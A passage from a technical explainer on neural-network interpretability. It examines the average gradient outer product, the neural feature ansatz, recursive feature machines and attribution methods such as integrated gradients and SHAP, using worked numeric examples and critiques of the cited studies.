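Once everyone in the test images has the same lips, the lips contain no information about who is wearing lipstick. The network was still right 87% of the time, so it could get nearly all of its accuracy from the rest of the face. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the eye region was chosen.

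The comparison between the two regions is less secure because the preprint does not give their sizes. If the eye region is larger, replacing it would probably do more damage for that reason alone. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the AGOP's diagonal to choose the eye region, so it consists of pixels to which the network was already known to be sensitive, but they do not say how they outlined the lips. The experiment therefore does not establish that the eyes matter about seven times as much as the lips.

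A fairer version would replace regions of equal area, including one that should be irrelevant, such as part of the forehead. It would also use eyes and lips from many people. Giving every face the same eyes supplies the same misleading information each time instead of removing the information the network uses there, and the effect may depend on whether the donor is wearing make-up.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the accuracy after replacing the eyes as slightly above chance, but 63.57% is almost 14 points above chance if half the people in the test images wear lipstick. They also report the network's size inconsistently, with five hidden layers in the caption but two, with five units each, in the methods section. A network that small might rely on one region more than a larger network would.

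Still, a fall of 27 points is too large to dismiss, and the RFM showed the same pattern. The AGOP located a region that few people would have guessed from the task, and replacing that region made the predictions much worse. It did not show which property of the region the network used. People who wear lipstick may often wear eye make-up too, but the network could also have used the shape of the eyebrows or something else that differs between people with and without lipstick. Telling these explanations apart would require changing one property at a time, for example by adding eye make-up to a face and changing nothing else.

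### How the matrix can mislead

Unlike replacing features, the AGOP doesn't require anyone to choose a neutral value for a missing pixel, because it examines only very small changes around real examples. This is a clear advantage, but both the small changes and the averaging create other problems.

A slope is a change in output per unit of input, so its size depends on the unit. Suppose someone converts the heights in a dataset from metres to centimetres and adjusts the network so that its predictions stay the same. A change of one centimetre has a hundredth of the effect of a change of one metre, so the slope for height falls by a factor of 100 and its diagonal entry by a factor of 10,000. If x₁ in the example were height, its entry would fall from 4 to 0.0004, far below the entry of 1 for x₂. The off-diagonal entries in its row and column would shrink by a factor of 100, which can also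 change the directions of the eigenvectors.

The usual remedy is to measure each input in standard deviations, which is equivalent to multiplying its diagonal entry by its variance. This also prevents large scores for inputs that never vary. If a pixel is always black in the training data and black is stored as zero, ordinary training never changes its first-layer weights. The slope for that pixel then reflects the random starting weights, so its AGOP score can be large. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first-layer weights very close to zero in many of their experiments, which keeps these unchanged weights small. Networks with ordinary starting weights may produce noisier pictures.

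An entry of 1 could mean that the output has a slope of 1 for every person in the dataset, or a slope of 10 for one person in a hundred and zero for the rest. In a medical model, the second case might be a laboratory value that determines the prediction for patients with a rare disease. If the slope for those patients were 5 instead of 10, the entry would be only 0.25, and an input that slightly adjusts everyone's prediction could easily rank above it.

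The AGOP for a dataset is the average of the AGOPs for its groups, weighted by group size, so computing one for each class, hospital or age group requires no new gradients. These separate AGOPs reveal differences only between the groups that the analyst chose to separate. Methods that attribute a single prediction to its inputs avoid averaging, but they don't summarize which inputs matter across the dataset.

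Many classifiers convert their final score into a probability with a function that saturates, or flattens out, near 0 and 1. For the common logistic function, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. After squaring, an example at 0.5 counts more than 600 times as much as one at 0.99, even if the network used the same feature in the same way for both. The matrix would then mostly describe examples near the boundary between classes.

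Taking gradients of the score before the final function avoids this problem. The networks in the preprint end in a weighted sum, so their outputs do not flatten in this way. But flat regions can also occur inside a network. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 for every x above 1, so its slope at x = 2 is zero. Reducing x to 0 still lowers the output to 0. If every example in the dataset has x above 1, the AGOP entry for x is zero even though the function depends on x.

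The opposite error is also possible, because a function can have a steep slope even where its output barely changes. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function never changes its output by more than 0.01. Yet the slope of this term swings between −10 and 10, and the square of the slope averages about 50 if the values of x are well spread. A large entry may therefore show only that the function is jagged, not that the feature matters in practice. Replacing the feature's value with others from the data, as in the lipstick experiment, can reveal both errors.

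The AGOP of whole images averages over examples at each pixel position, so it depends on features being aligned across images. It works for CelebA because the faces are centred, so the eyes fall on roughly the same pixels in every photograph. It works for the star because the star was always in the same corner. If the star appeared at a random position, any given pixel would belong to it in fewer than one image in a hundred, and the AGOP's diagonal would be spread thinly over the image even if the network relied entirely on the star.

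### Convolutional networks and language models

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small filters to every patch of an image, so a pattern can produce the same response wherever it occurs. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the AGOP to these networks by computing the gradient with respect to each patch, forming the outer product, and adding up the results over all patches and images. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the matrix is only 27 by 27, whatever the size of the image.

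The patch version shows which local patterns affect the output, but not where they are in an image. To locate them, Beaglehole and colleagues apply the square root of the matrix to each patch of a chosen image and plot the size of the result. For VGG11 and AlexNet, two standard networks trained on ImageNet, the plots emphasised objects and their edges. A convolutional version of the RFM, trained on photographs of house numbers, also produced patterns that detect edges, including those in ImageNet photographs.

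These results support the idea that early layers detect edges. They are much less informative about how a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, since edges are useful for almost any image task. Moving to patches solves the problem of alignment, but it no longer identifies a specific region that someone could replace and test, which is what made the lipstick experiment useful.

The 2024 *Science* article *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* extended the claim from fully connected networks to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer-based language models. Its main evidence is the match between the AGOP and what the networks had learned. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) describes the AGOP and the weights as highly correlated in every layer of trained networks, including vision transformers and GPT-family models. Researchers are still studying why the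 two agree, and in *FACT*, Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture behind this agreement an educated guess that lacks a theoretical basis.

The matrix also has to be read differently for a language model. A word can't be increased by a small amount, so the gradient is taken with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model. The rows and columns of the AGOP therefore correspond to positions in that list, not to words. An eigenvector is a direction in the model's internal space, and researchers still have to find out what, if anything, it means. A high correlation with the weights doesn't show what the direction means or which words in a prompt determined the answer.

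Work on larger models has mostly used the AGOP for other purposes. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists recent applications of RFMs, including monitoring and steering AI models, making predictions from tabular data, speeding up optimisation, and studying feature learning itself.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) fits an RFM to a language model's activations and uses the eigenvectors of its AGOP as concept vectors, which are directions in activation space associated with named concepts. An RFM can find a concept that spreads over several directions or depends nonlinearly on the activations, where a linear model would fail. The AGOP is computed from the RFM's gradients, not the language model's, so its eigenvectors show which directions help the RFM predict the concept. The language model's output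 may not depend on those directions.

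## Whether the trained weights show the same selection

The AGOP describes the function that a trained network computes, but not how the network came to depend on some input directions more than others, or whether its weights have the same pattern. A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, which has one row for each unit. The layer's neural feature matrix is WᵀW. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights attached to one input, and the leading eigenvectors are the directions the layer amplifies most.

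In 2022, Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that training makes each layer's neural feature matrix proportional to the AGOP computed with respect to that layer's input. This is the neural feature ansatz. It adds a claim about learning: training builds into every layer a weighting of the layer's inputs by their influence on the output. The 2022 version has no exponent, but later papers raise the AGOP to a power s:

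WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ

Raising the matrix to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The ansatz therefore implies that a layer amplifies the AGOP's eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues, whatever the value of s. The exponent only sets how steeply the amplification falls from one direction to the next. If the ansatz holds, someone with the weights can see, without any data, which features a network selects, and someone who can only compute gradients can work out the pattern in the weights.

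The ansatz has to be a claim about training, because the function a network computes does not determine its weights. In the four-unit network that matches f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃, raising the weight into h₄ from 1 to 100 would not change any prediction, because the output does not depend on h₄. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves the output the same. Both changes alter the neural feature matrix but not the AGOP.

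Weight decay, a common part of training, removes much of this freedom by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty pushes the weight into h₄ to zero, because it contributes nothing. For each of the other units, the penalty is smallest when the squared incoming weights add up to the squared outgoing weight. The table shows the effect of making both changes by hand.

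| Diagonal of the matrix | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Square root of the AGOP | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neural feature matrix, original weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neural feature matrix, rebalanced weights | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two matrices are exactly proportional. The similarity between the full neural feature matrix and the square root of the AGOP rises from 0.54 to 0.96, although the function has not changed.

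### Agreement in trained networks

The broadest evidence in the 2022 preprint comes from 121 classification tasks on tabular data. For each task, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units and compared the two matrices layer by layer. The median correlation was above 0.85, compared with at least 0.97 for the first layer in the face-photograph tasks. In a smaller network that detected rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the later ones. The agreement also held for several other activation functions and for Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

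The team made agreement more likely by starting the first-layer weights near zero and by subtracting the starting weights from the final ones before computing the neural feature matrix. Random starting weights add a component unrelated to the task, so subtracting them isolates what training contributed. The experiments therefore tested the change in the weights rather than the finished network's weights. Anyone who downloads a trained model without its starting weights can't repeat the subtraction.

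The match was weaker in networks with larger starting weights and in very wide networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues take this as support for the ansatz, since other research suggests that such networks learn features less. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the ansatz harder to refute, because one can always explain a poor match by saying that the network did not learn features.

A high score should also be compared with a baseline. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) compared the matrices in a network with five linear layers. The cosine similarity was 1.000 after training, but it was already 0.915 before training. The 2022 preprint does include one useful control, which showed that the trained neural feature matrix correlated better with the AGOP than with the matrix from the random starting weights.

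Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proved the ansatz in some restricted settings. In the simplest, there is one training example x, and only the first layer trains, starting from zero. Every update adds a multiple of x to each row of W, so each row remains a multiple of x. The gradient of the output is a combination of those rows, so it is also a multiple of x, and both matrices are proportional to x·xᵀ. With several examples, the updates mix different inputs in changing proportions, so this argument holds only for the first training step.

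### A theorem about converged networks

In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, an earlier version of the *FACT* paper, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula that must hold. They started from the fact that the gradient of the total loss with respect to the weights is zero once training has converged.

Let hᵢ be the layer's input activations for example i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output, W·hᵢ. The total loss is the average loss over n examples plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The derivation has four steps.

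1. The gradient of the total loss with respect to W is λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ. The first term comes from weight decay and the second from the data.
2. At convergence this gradient is zero, so λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.
3. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ gives λWᵀW + (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵀgᵢhᵢᵀ = 0. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, written ∇ℓᵢ.
4. Rearranging and dividing by λ gives the theorem:

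WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ hᵢᵀ

A network with a single weight w provides a quick check. Suppose it predicts w·x, its only training example is x = 1 with the answer 1, its loss is half the squared error, and λ is 0.25. The total loss is lowest at w = 0.8. The loss gradient with respect to the input is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.16. Dividing by −0.25 gives 0.64, which is w².

The theorem holds at any point where training stops changing the weights, so it doesn't establish whether the learned features are good. It applies to any layer that affects the output only through multiplication by W, whatever the architecture. The right-hand side combines the values of the layer's inputs with how much the loss would fall if each input increased. The AGOP uses neither the loss nor the input values.

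In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the theorem's matrix generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did at the end of training. The formula isn't expected to hold earlier in training, and for most of the CIFAR-10 run the correlation was low before it rose sharply. The formula also requires weight decay. In the one-weight example, the penalty leaves an error of 0.2, and without an error the loss gradient would be zero. For inspecting a finished model, the AGOP has the further advantage of not requiring the training labels or the value of λ.

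Boix-Adsera and colleagues partly explain why the AGOP usually agrees with the weights anyway. They analyse a class of kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. For these models, the AGOP is a sum with one term for each pair of training examples. The product of the theorem's matrix and the current feature matrix is a sum of the same terms, differing only in how much each pair counts. In both sums, pairs of similar examples count for more. In an experiment on modular addition, the two sets of pair weights were almost proportional.

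### Cases where the match breaks down

The same paper constructs data on which the ansatz fails badly. The outcome is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly every example is (1, 1, 0, 0). About one example in 100,000 has four values drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2.

At (1, 1, 0, 0), the slope is 0.02 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for x₃ and x₄, because x₃ and x₄ are each multiplied by zero. The rare examples have large slopes for x₃ and x₄ but barely affect the average. For the outcome function itself, the AGOP's diagonal entry is about 0.0004 for x₁ and 0.00002 for x₃.

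The weights show the opposite pattern. To fit the rare examples, the network needs a coefficient of 1 on x₃x₄ but only 0.02 on x₁x₂, and weight decay keeps the weights no larger than necessary. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on this problem, the neural feature matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the theorem's matrix and less than 0.068 with the AGOP. They prove that, for any exponent, suitable settings can bring the AGOP's similarity arbitrarily close to zero.

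This dataset is extreme, but a similar problem could arise with a laboratory value that matters only for patients with a rare disease. The AGOP is correct about typical examples, but the weights show that the network also learned a way to process unusual ones. Someone who looked only at the AGOP could easily miss x₃ and x₄.

Tansley and colleagues give an example that does not depend on unusual data. A network with two hidden units, one for each input, can compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) exactly, and its neural feature matrix is zero off the diagonal. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, each unit is active for half of the examples and both are active together for a quarter, so the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. Every positive power of the AGOP has nonzero entries off the diagonal, so none is proportional to the neural feature matrix.

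The usual measure of agreement, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices, can be exactly 1 even when the matrices are not proportional. This happens here if the two units have equal weights, because each matrix then has one value on the diagonal and another off it. Adding a third unit that responds to x₁ + x₂ but has no effect on the output can, however, make the matrices exactly proportional. A high correlation is less likely to arise by accident between large matrices, but it still doesn't establish proportionality.

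The correct exponent also depends on depth. Tansley and colleagues prove that it is 1/L for a network of L linear layers, provided that adjacent layers start out balanced and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. For example, if each layer is a single weight w, the slope of the output is w to the power L, and the AGOP is w to the power 2L. The first layer's neural feature matrix is w², which is the L-th root of the AGOP. With weight decay, layers that start out unbalanced approach the same relationship over time. In experiments with ordinary training steps, deeper networks took longer to reach it.

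A deep network may therefore appear to violate the ansatz with an exponent of ½ when only the exponent is wrong. Choosing the best-fitting exponent avoids this, but gives the ansatz an adjustable parameter that the theorem does not need. The 1/L result applies to linear layers, and no such formula covers nonlinear networks in general.

The choice of training algorithm can also make the two matrices differ. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a "teacher" network whose output depends on a few known directions. At the end of long ReLU runs, 83–90% of the AGOP's total eigenvalue lay in those directions, so the trained network's output depended mainly on them, but they held only 29–50% of the total squared weight.

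Kumar used an idealised version of Muon, a training algorithm whose updates are the same size in every direction where the gradient is not zero. A direction that hardly affects the loss can therefore change the weights as much as an important one, and the update rule in these experiments has no weight decay to remove the excess later. The AGOP can still concentrate on the relevant directions because weights in different units can cancel in the output, whereas their squares always add up in the neural feature matrix.

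Kumar concludes that the simplest form of the ansatz, with s = 1, fails in these networks, but did not test other exponents. Changing the exponent could make a large difference. If eight of 50 directions are relevant and equally share 85% of the AGOP's total eigenvalue, while the other 42 equally share the rest, taking the square root of every eigenvalue lowers the relevant share to 51%, close to the top of the range Kumar measured for the weights. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that large weights alone do not identify what a network relies on, but it may not rule out the square-root version of the ansatz.

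The AGOP is the safer starting point for finding input features, and the weights are a useful cross-check. A mismatch between the two may come from leftover starting weights, a wrong exponent, the training algorithm, or a feature that matters only in rare cases. Replacing that feature's value in unusual examples can distinguish the last cause from the others.

### Recursive feature machines

Even a perfect match after training would not show that the AGOP drives learning, because another mechanism could produce the same match. For example, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) propose in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that layers with very small starting weights select directions by their correlation with the labels. A more direct test is to add AGOP reweighting, as the RFM does, to a model that otherwise cannot learn features, and see whether the model starts to behave like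 a neural network.

The usual RFM is built on a kernel machine, which predicts using a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. The similarity falls as the distance between two inputs grows. An ordinary kernel machine uses a measure of distance fixed in advance, while an RFM learns it in the form of a feature matrix M, with the squared distance between x and z equal to (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

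1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that every input counts equally.
2. Compute the similarity between every pair of training examples under the current M.
3. Solve a system of linear equations for the weights that make the predictions fit the training data, often with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Compute the fitted predictor's AGOP over the training examples.
5. Replace M with the AGOP, or with a power of it such as ½ or ¼, and return to step 2.

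People who use RFMs typically stop within ten rounds and keep the round that predicts best on held-out data. If the first fit recovered f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃ exactly and s were 1, the new M would have the diagonal (4, 1, 1, 0). Two examples that differed only in x₄ would then be at distance zero, and a difference in x₁ would produce twice the distance of the same difference in x₂. A real first fit is less accurate, so the procedure could in principle reinforce its own early mistakes.

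*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* shows that this does not happen in a linear version where the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With unlimited data, the first update finds exactly the relevant directions, and later rounds only change their relative weights. With n examples and d inputs, the error in the feature matrix shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and it does not build up over the rounds even though each round reuses the same data.

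Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that the RFM outperformed the other methods in a comparison of 182 models on 121 real tabular datasets, and took 40 minutes while neural networks took five hours. To isolate the benefit of learning features, Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the same kernel with and without the feature update on 120 datasets. Average test accuracy was 85.10% with the update and 83.71% without it. They also replaced the AGOP in step 5 with a matrix based on their theorem, which gave 85.22%. Learning features therefore raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on average, but the two versions performed so similarly that the results give no reason to think the AGOP in particular is responsible.

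*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to larger tables and to data where a single average can hide differences between groups. It splits the data at the median along the AGOP's leading eigenvector, repeats this within each half, and fits a separate RFM to each final group. In one artificial dataset, the outcome depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. With a single RFM, all seven inputs would appear relevant. xRFM first split on x₀ and then identified the right three inputs in each half.

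xRFM had the best overall results of the 32 methods compared on the 100 regression datasets in TALENT, a benchmark of tabular datasets, and ranked third on the 200 classification datasets. Beaglehole and colleagues also introduced new kernels and more extensive tuning, so the gain over the original RFM does not come only from the splits.

Synthetic problems provide a closer comparison with neural networks. Sparse parity resembles the earlier problem with 30 inputs, because the outcome depends only on the sign of the product of a few inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used 50 inputs, of which two, three or four were relevant. Both the AGOP version and the theorem version found the relevant inputs within five rounds, though with four relevant inputs they learned from 50,000 examples. With half as many examples, the theorem version showed a sudden improvement like the one seen in neural networks.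 It could also become unstable if it kept running after finding the answer.

### Different feature matrices for the same task

Addition modulo 61 works like adding hours on a clock with 61 hours. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained an RFM to do this addition on some of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They encoded each number as 61 inputs, with a 1 in the position for its value and zeros elsewhere, so each pair had 122 inputs.

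The RFM fitted its training pairs perfectly in every round. For about eight rounds, its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero and its test error did not improve. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100%. This is grokking in a model that is not a neural network and does not use gradient descent. A measure of structure in the feature matrix improved steadily from the start, even during the rounds when accuracy and test error did not.

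The structure consists of circulant blocks, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Mallinar and colleagues found similar blocks in neural networks trained on the same tasks. The pattern suits modular arithmetic because each entry depends only on the relative position of two numbers on the clock.

The diagonal, which was very informative for photographs, is useless here because it has the same value for all 122 inputs. The values are equal because every possible value of each number matters equally. All the useful information is in the relationships between inputs. For multiplication and division, even the full matrix looks disordered until someone rearranges its rows and columns using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. An analyst who did not know the task would probably not think of this.

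When Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran both versions of the RFM on modular addition with the same training and test pairs, both reached 100% test accuracy. Their feature matrices differed, but both had circulant blocks. Mallinar and colleagues had already found that an ordinary kernel machine learns these tasks easily if its inputs first pass through a random circulant matrix. The same transformation also greatly shortened neural network training. The circulant pattern seems to matter for solving the task, while the particular numbers in the matrix can vary widely.

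A feature matrix can therefore accurately describe one model without being the only solution to the task. Two models trained on the same data, both with perfect accuracy, may weight combinations of inputs differently, so an analysis of one is not evidence about the details of the other. But comparing their matrices entry by entry can make the models look unrelated even when they share the structure that solves the task.

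## Attributing a single prediction to its inputs

A bank that refuses a loan may have to tell the applicant why. Knowing which inputs the network relies on across all applicants is not enough, because the inputs that matter most on average may have counted in this applicant's favour. For the example f = 2x₁ + x₂·x₃, the AGOP's diagonal is (4, 1, 1, 0). We cannot tell from it that x₂ = 1 raises the output when x₃ is 1 and lowers it when x₃ is −1.

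### Gradient times input

In a linear model with no constant term, the output is the sum of each input's coefficient times its value, so each product is that input's share. Gradient times input extends this to networks by treating the slope at the current input as the coefficient:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (1, 1, 1), the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 4, although the output is 3, because the product x₂·x₃ contributes 1 to the output and that 1 is counted twice, once for x₂ and once for x₃.

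Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call multiplying each input by its gradient a reasonable starting point, but show that it fails where a function flattens out, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) does above x = 1. At x = 2 the input gets no credit, even though only that input could have raised the output. An input of zero also gets no credit, whatever its gradient, which is a problem when zero is informative, as in "no previous defaults".

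### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

To avoid flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues measure the slopes all the way from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input. If x′ is the baseline, the integrated gradient for input i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A program takes equally spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient over those points, and multiplies each input's average gradient by the difference between its actual and baseline values. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so it is easy to check whether the program used enough points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

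With a baseline of zero, the points on the line to (1, 1, 1) have the form (α, α, α). The slope for x₁ is always 2. The slope for x₂ is the current value of x₃, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. The scores are therefore 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3. With a baseline of (−1, −1, −1), the slope for x₂ runs from −1 to 1 and averages zero, so the scores are 4, 0 and 0.

Both answers are correct, but they compare the prediction with different baselines. The first divides up the rise from f = 0 at the zero baseline to 3. The second divides up the rise from −1 to 3 and attributes all of it to x₁, because x₂·x₃ equals 1 at both ends. The output still depends on x₂ even though x₂ scores zero in the second answer, since changing x₂ alone to −1 would lower the output by 2.

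The baseline also determines which untested parts of the network affect the explanation. The table compares the formula with the four-unit network that matches it on all sixteen inputs in the dataset.

| Method at (1, 1, 1) | Formula: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Network: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (−1, −1, −1) | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
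| Integrated gradients, averaged over all sixteen inputs as baselines | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 |

As in the replacement test, the network and the formula disagree away from the data. At zero, the network gives −3 and the formula gives 0, which changes every score in the second row. Baselines from the dataset remove the disagreement in this example but may not in others, because the line between two real examples can also pass through unfamiliar inputs.

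For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline because it contains no objects. But integrated gradients then gives every black pixel in the photograph a score of zero, because the pixel's value matches the baseline. In the experiment where a black star marked every plane, the star's pixels would score zero however heavily the network relied on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common baselines, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

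Even with a fixed baseline, credit can be divided in more than one way. SHAP, another widely used method, switches features from replacement values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this averaging with integrated gradients on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Averaging over orders gives each input half, because the output rises only once both inputs have their actual values. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them along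 with the scores.

The scores can still be useful for debugging. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This led them to examine the architecture, and they confirmed that a flaw in it made atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contribute identically.

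### Grad-CAM

Gradients with respect to individual pixels are often noisy. Grad-CAM instead uses the activations of a late convolutional layer, which form a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different pattern. It weights each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the grids together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting map shows roughly where the patterns that support a class occur, but it can't be sharper than the grid. In tests on small images, *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) found that a grid of 2 by 2 cells made Grad-CAM almost useless for locating objects. Networks for larger images usually have finer grids.

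### Using the AGOP for a single input

A single gradient is noisy and the AGOP is the same for every input, but the two can be combined into a score that needs no baseline. In the same paper, Katakam multiplies the size of the gradient at each pixel by a weight. To get the weight, the pixel's entry on the AGOP's diagonal is divided by the largest diagonal entry, and the square root is taken of the result. A pixel scores highly if the output is sensitive to it in this image and usually sensitive to it in others. For f at (1, 1, 1), the weights for the first three inputs are 1, ½ and ½, so the scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

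The main test used images of 8 by 8 pixels in which a four-pixel shape determined the class. A second test used rendered scenes and a larger network that classified each scene by whether most of its objects were metal or rubber. The table shows how well each method's map overlapped with the shape or the objects, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Random map | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | AGOP-weighted gradient | AGOP diagonal alone |
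|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape brightens the background | 0.059 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.235 |
| Shape multiplies the background | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.129 | 0.149 |

Weighting the gradient by the AGOP helps when the informative pixels stay in the same place. When the shape moves, the weighting adds almost nothing to the plain gradient, and integrated gradients does far better. On rendered scenes, the weighted gradient did no better than a random map. Katakam presents this result as an 18% improvement over integrated gradients, which did worse than random. The best method on these scenes was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image and scored 0.179.

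The weighting also reintroduces a weakness of dataset averages, because it understates any input that determines this prediction but rarely matters for others.

For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses the whole AGOP matrix. It drops the directions with eigenvalues below 1% of the largest and multiplies the gradient by what remains. It then multiplies each entry of the result by the difference between that input's value and its average, takes absolute values, and rescales the scores to add up to 1. For f at (1, 1, 1), this gives x₁ 80% of the credit and x₂ and x₃ 10% each, compared with 50%, 25% and 25% for gradient times input. Multiplying by the AGOP gives even more of the credit to an input that already has the steepest slope.

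Katakam compared the method with gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The comparison used three artificial datasets with 20 inputs each, only five or six of which affected the outcome. The new method gave the irrelevant inputs 7%, 24% and 40% of the credit on the three datasets, while SHAP gave them 16%, 41% and 50%. Its ranking of the inputs also agreed best with the reference ranking on all three, though its lead was clear on only one, where its correlation was 0.534 and SHAP's was 0.466. It ran at least 350 times faster than SHAP.

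These results are weaker evidence about the network than they seem, because the reference scores come from the function that generated the data. On the two nonlinear datasets, the networks fitted every training example, including those with randomly altered labels, but were right on only about 85% of new ones. A network may well use the irrelevant inputs to memorise altered labels. If so, filtering those inputs out would make the explanation a less accurate account of the network, even as it matched the data-generating function better.

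The real datasets had no reference scores, so Katakam used remove and retrain on records of income and credit card default. With 0–50% of the inputs removed, average accuracy ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data and from 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit data, depending on the method that chose the inputs. No method was consistently best, and the AGOP method came last of five on income and third on credit. For four of the methods, removing the top 5–10% of inputs on the income data slightly raised accuracy, probably because other columns held the same information. The test gives little reason to choose one method over another on these datasets, and it does not assess explanations of individual predictions.

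### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring an input's effect from its score can be no better than guessing. People often make such inferences, reading a positive score as a sign that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score near zero as a sign that the input has no effect. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival because their Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) were near zero.

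Two functions of a single input show why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. The first function is x. The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x would raise the first function and lower the second. An applicant who learned only that income contributed +1 to a credit score couldn't tell whether a higher income would raise the score.

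The theorem extends this to many inputs under three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and can bend elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models do not.

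A rule might use the input's score to tell apart two behaviours of a model near that input, such as rising and falling. For any such rule and any two behaviours, the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour, taken across models, add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof constructs, for any behaviour and any score, a model that has both.

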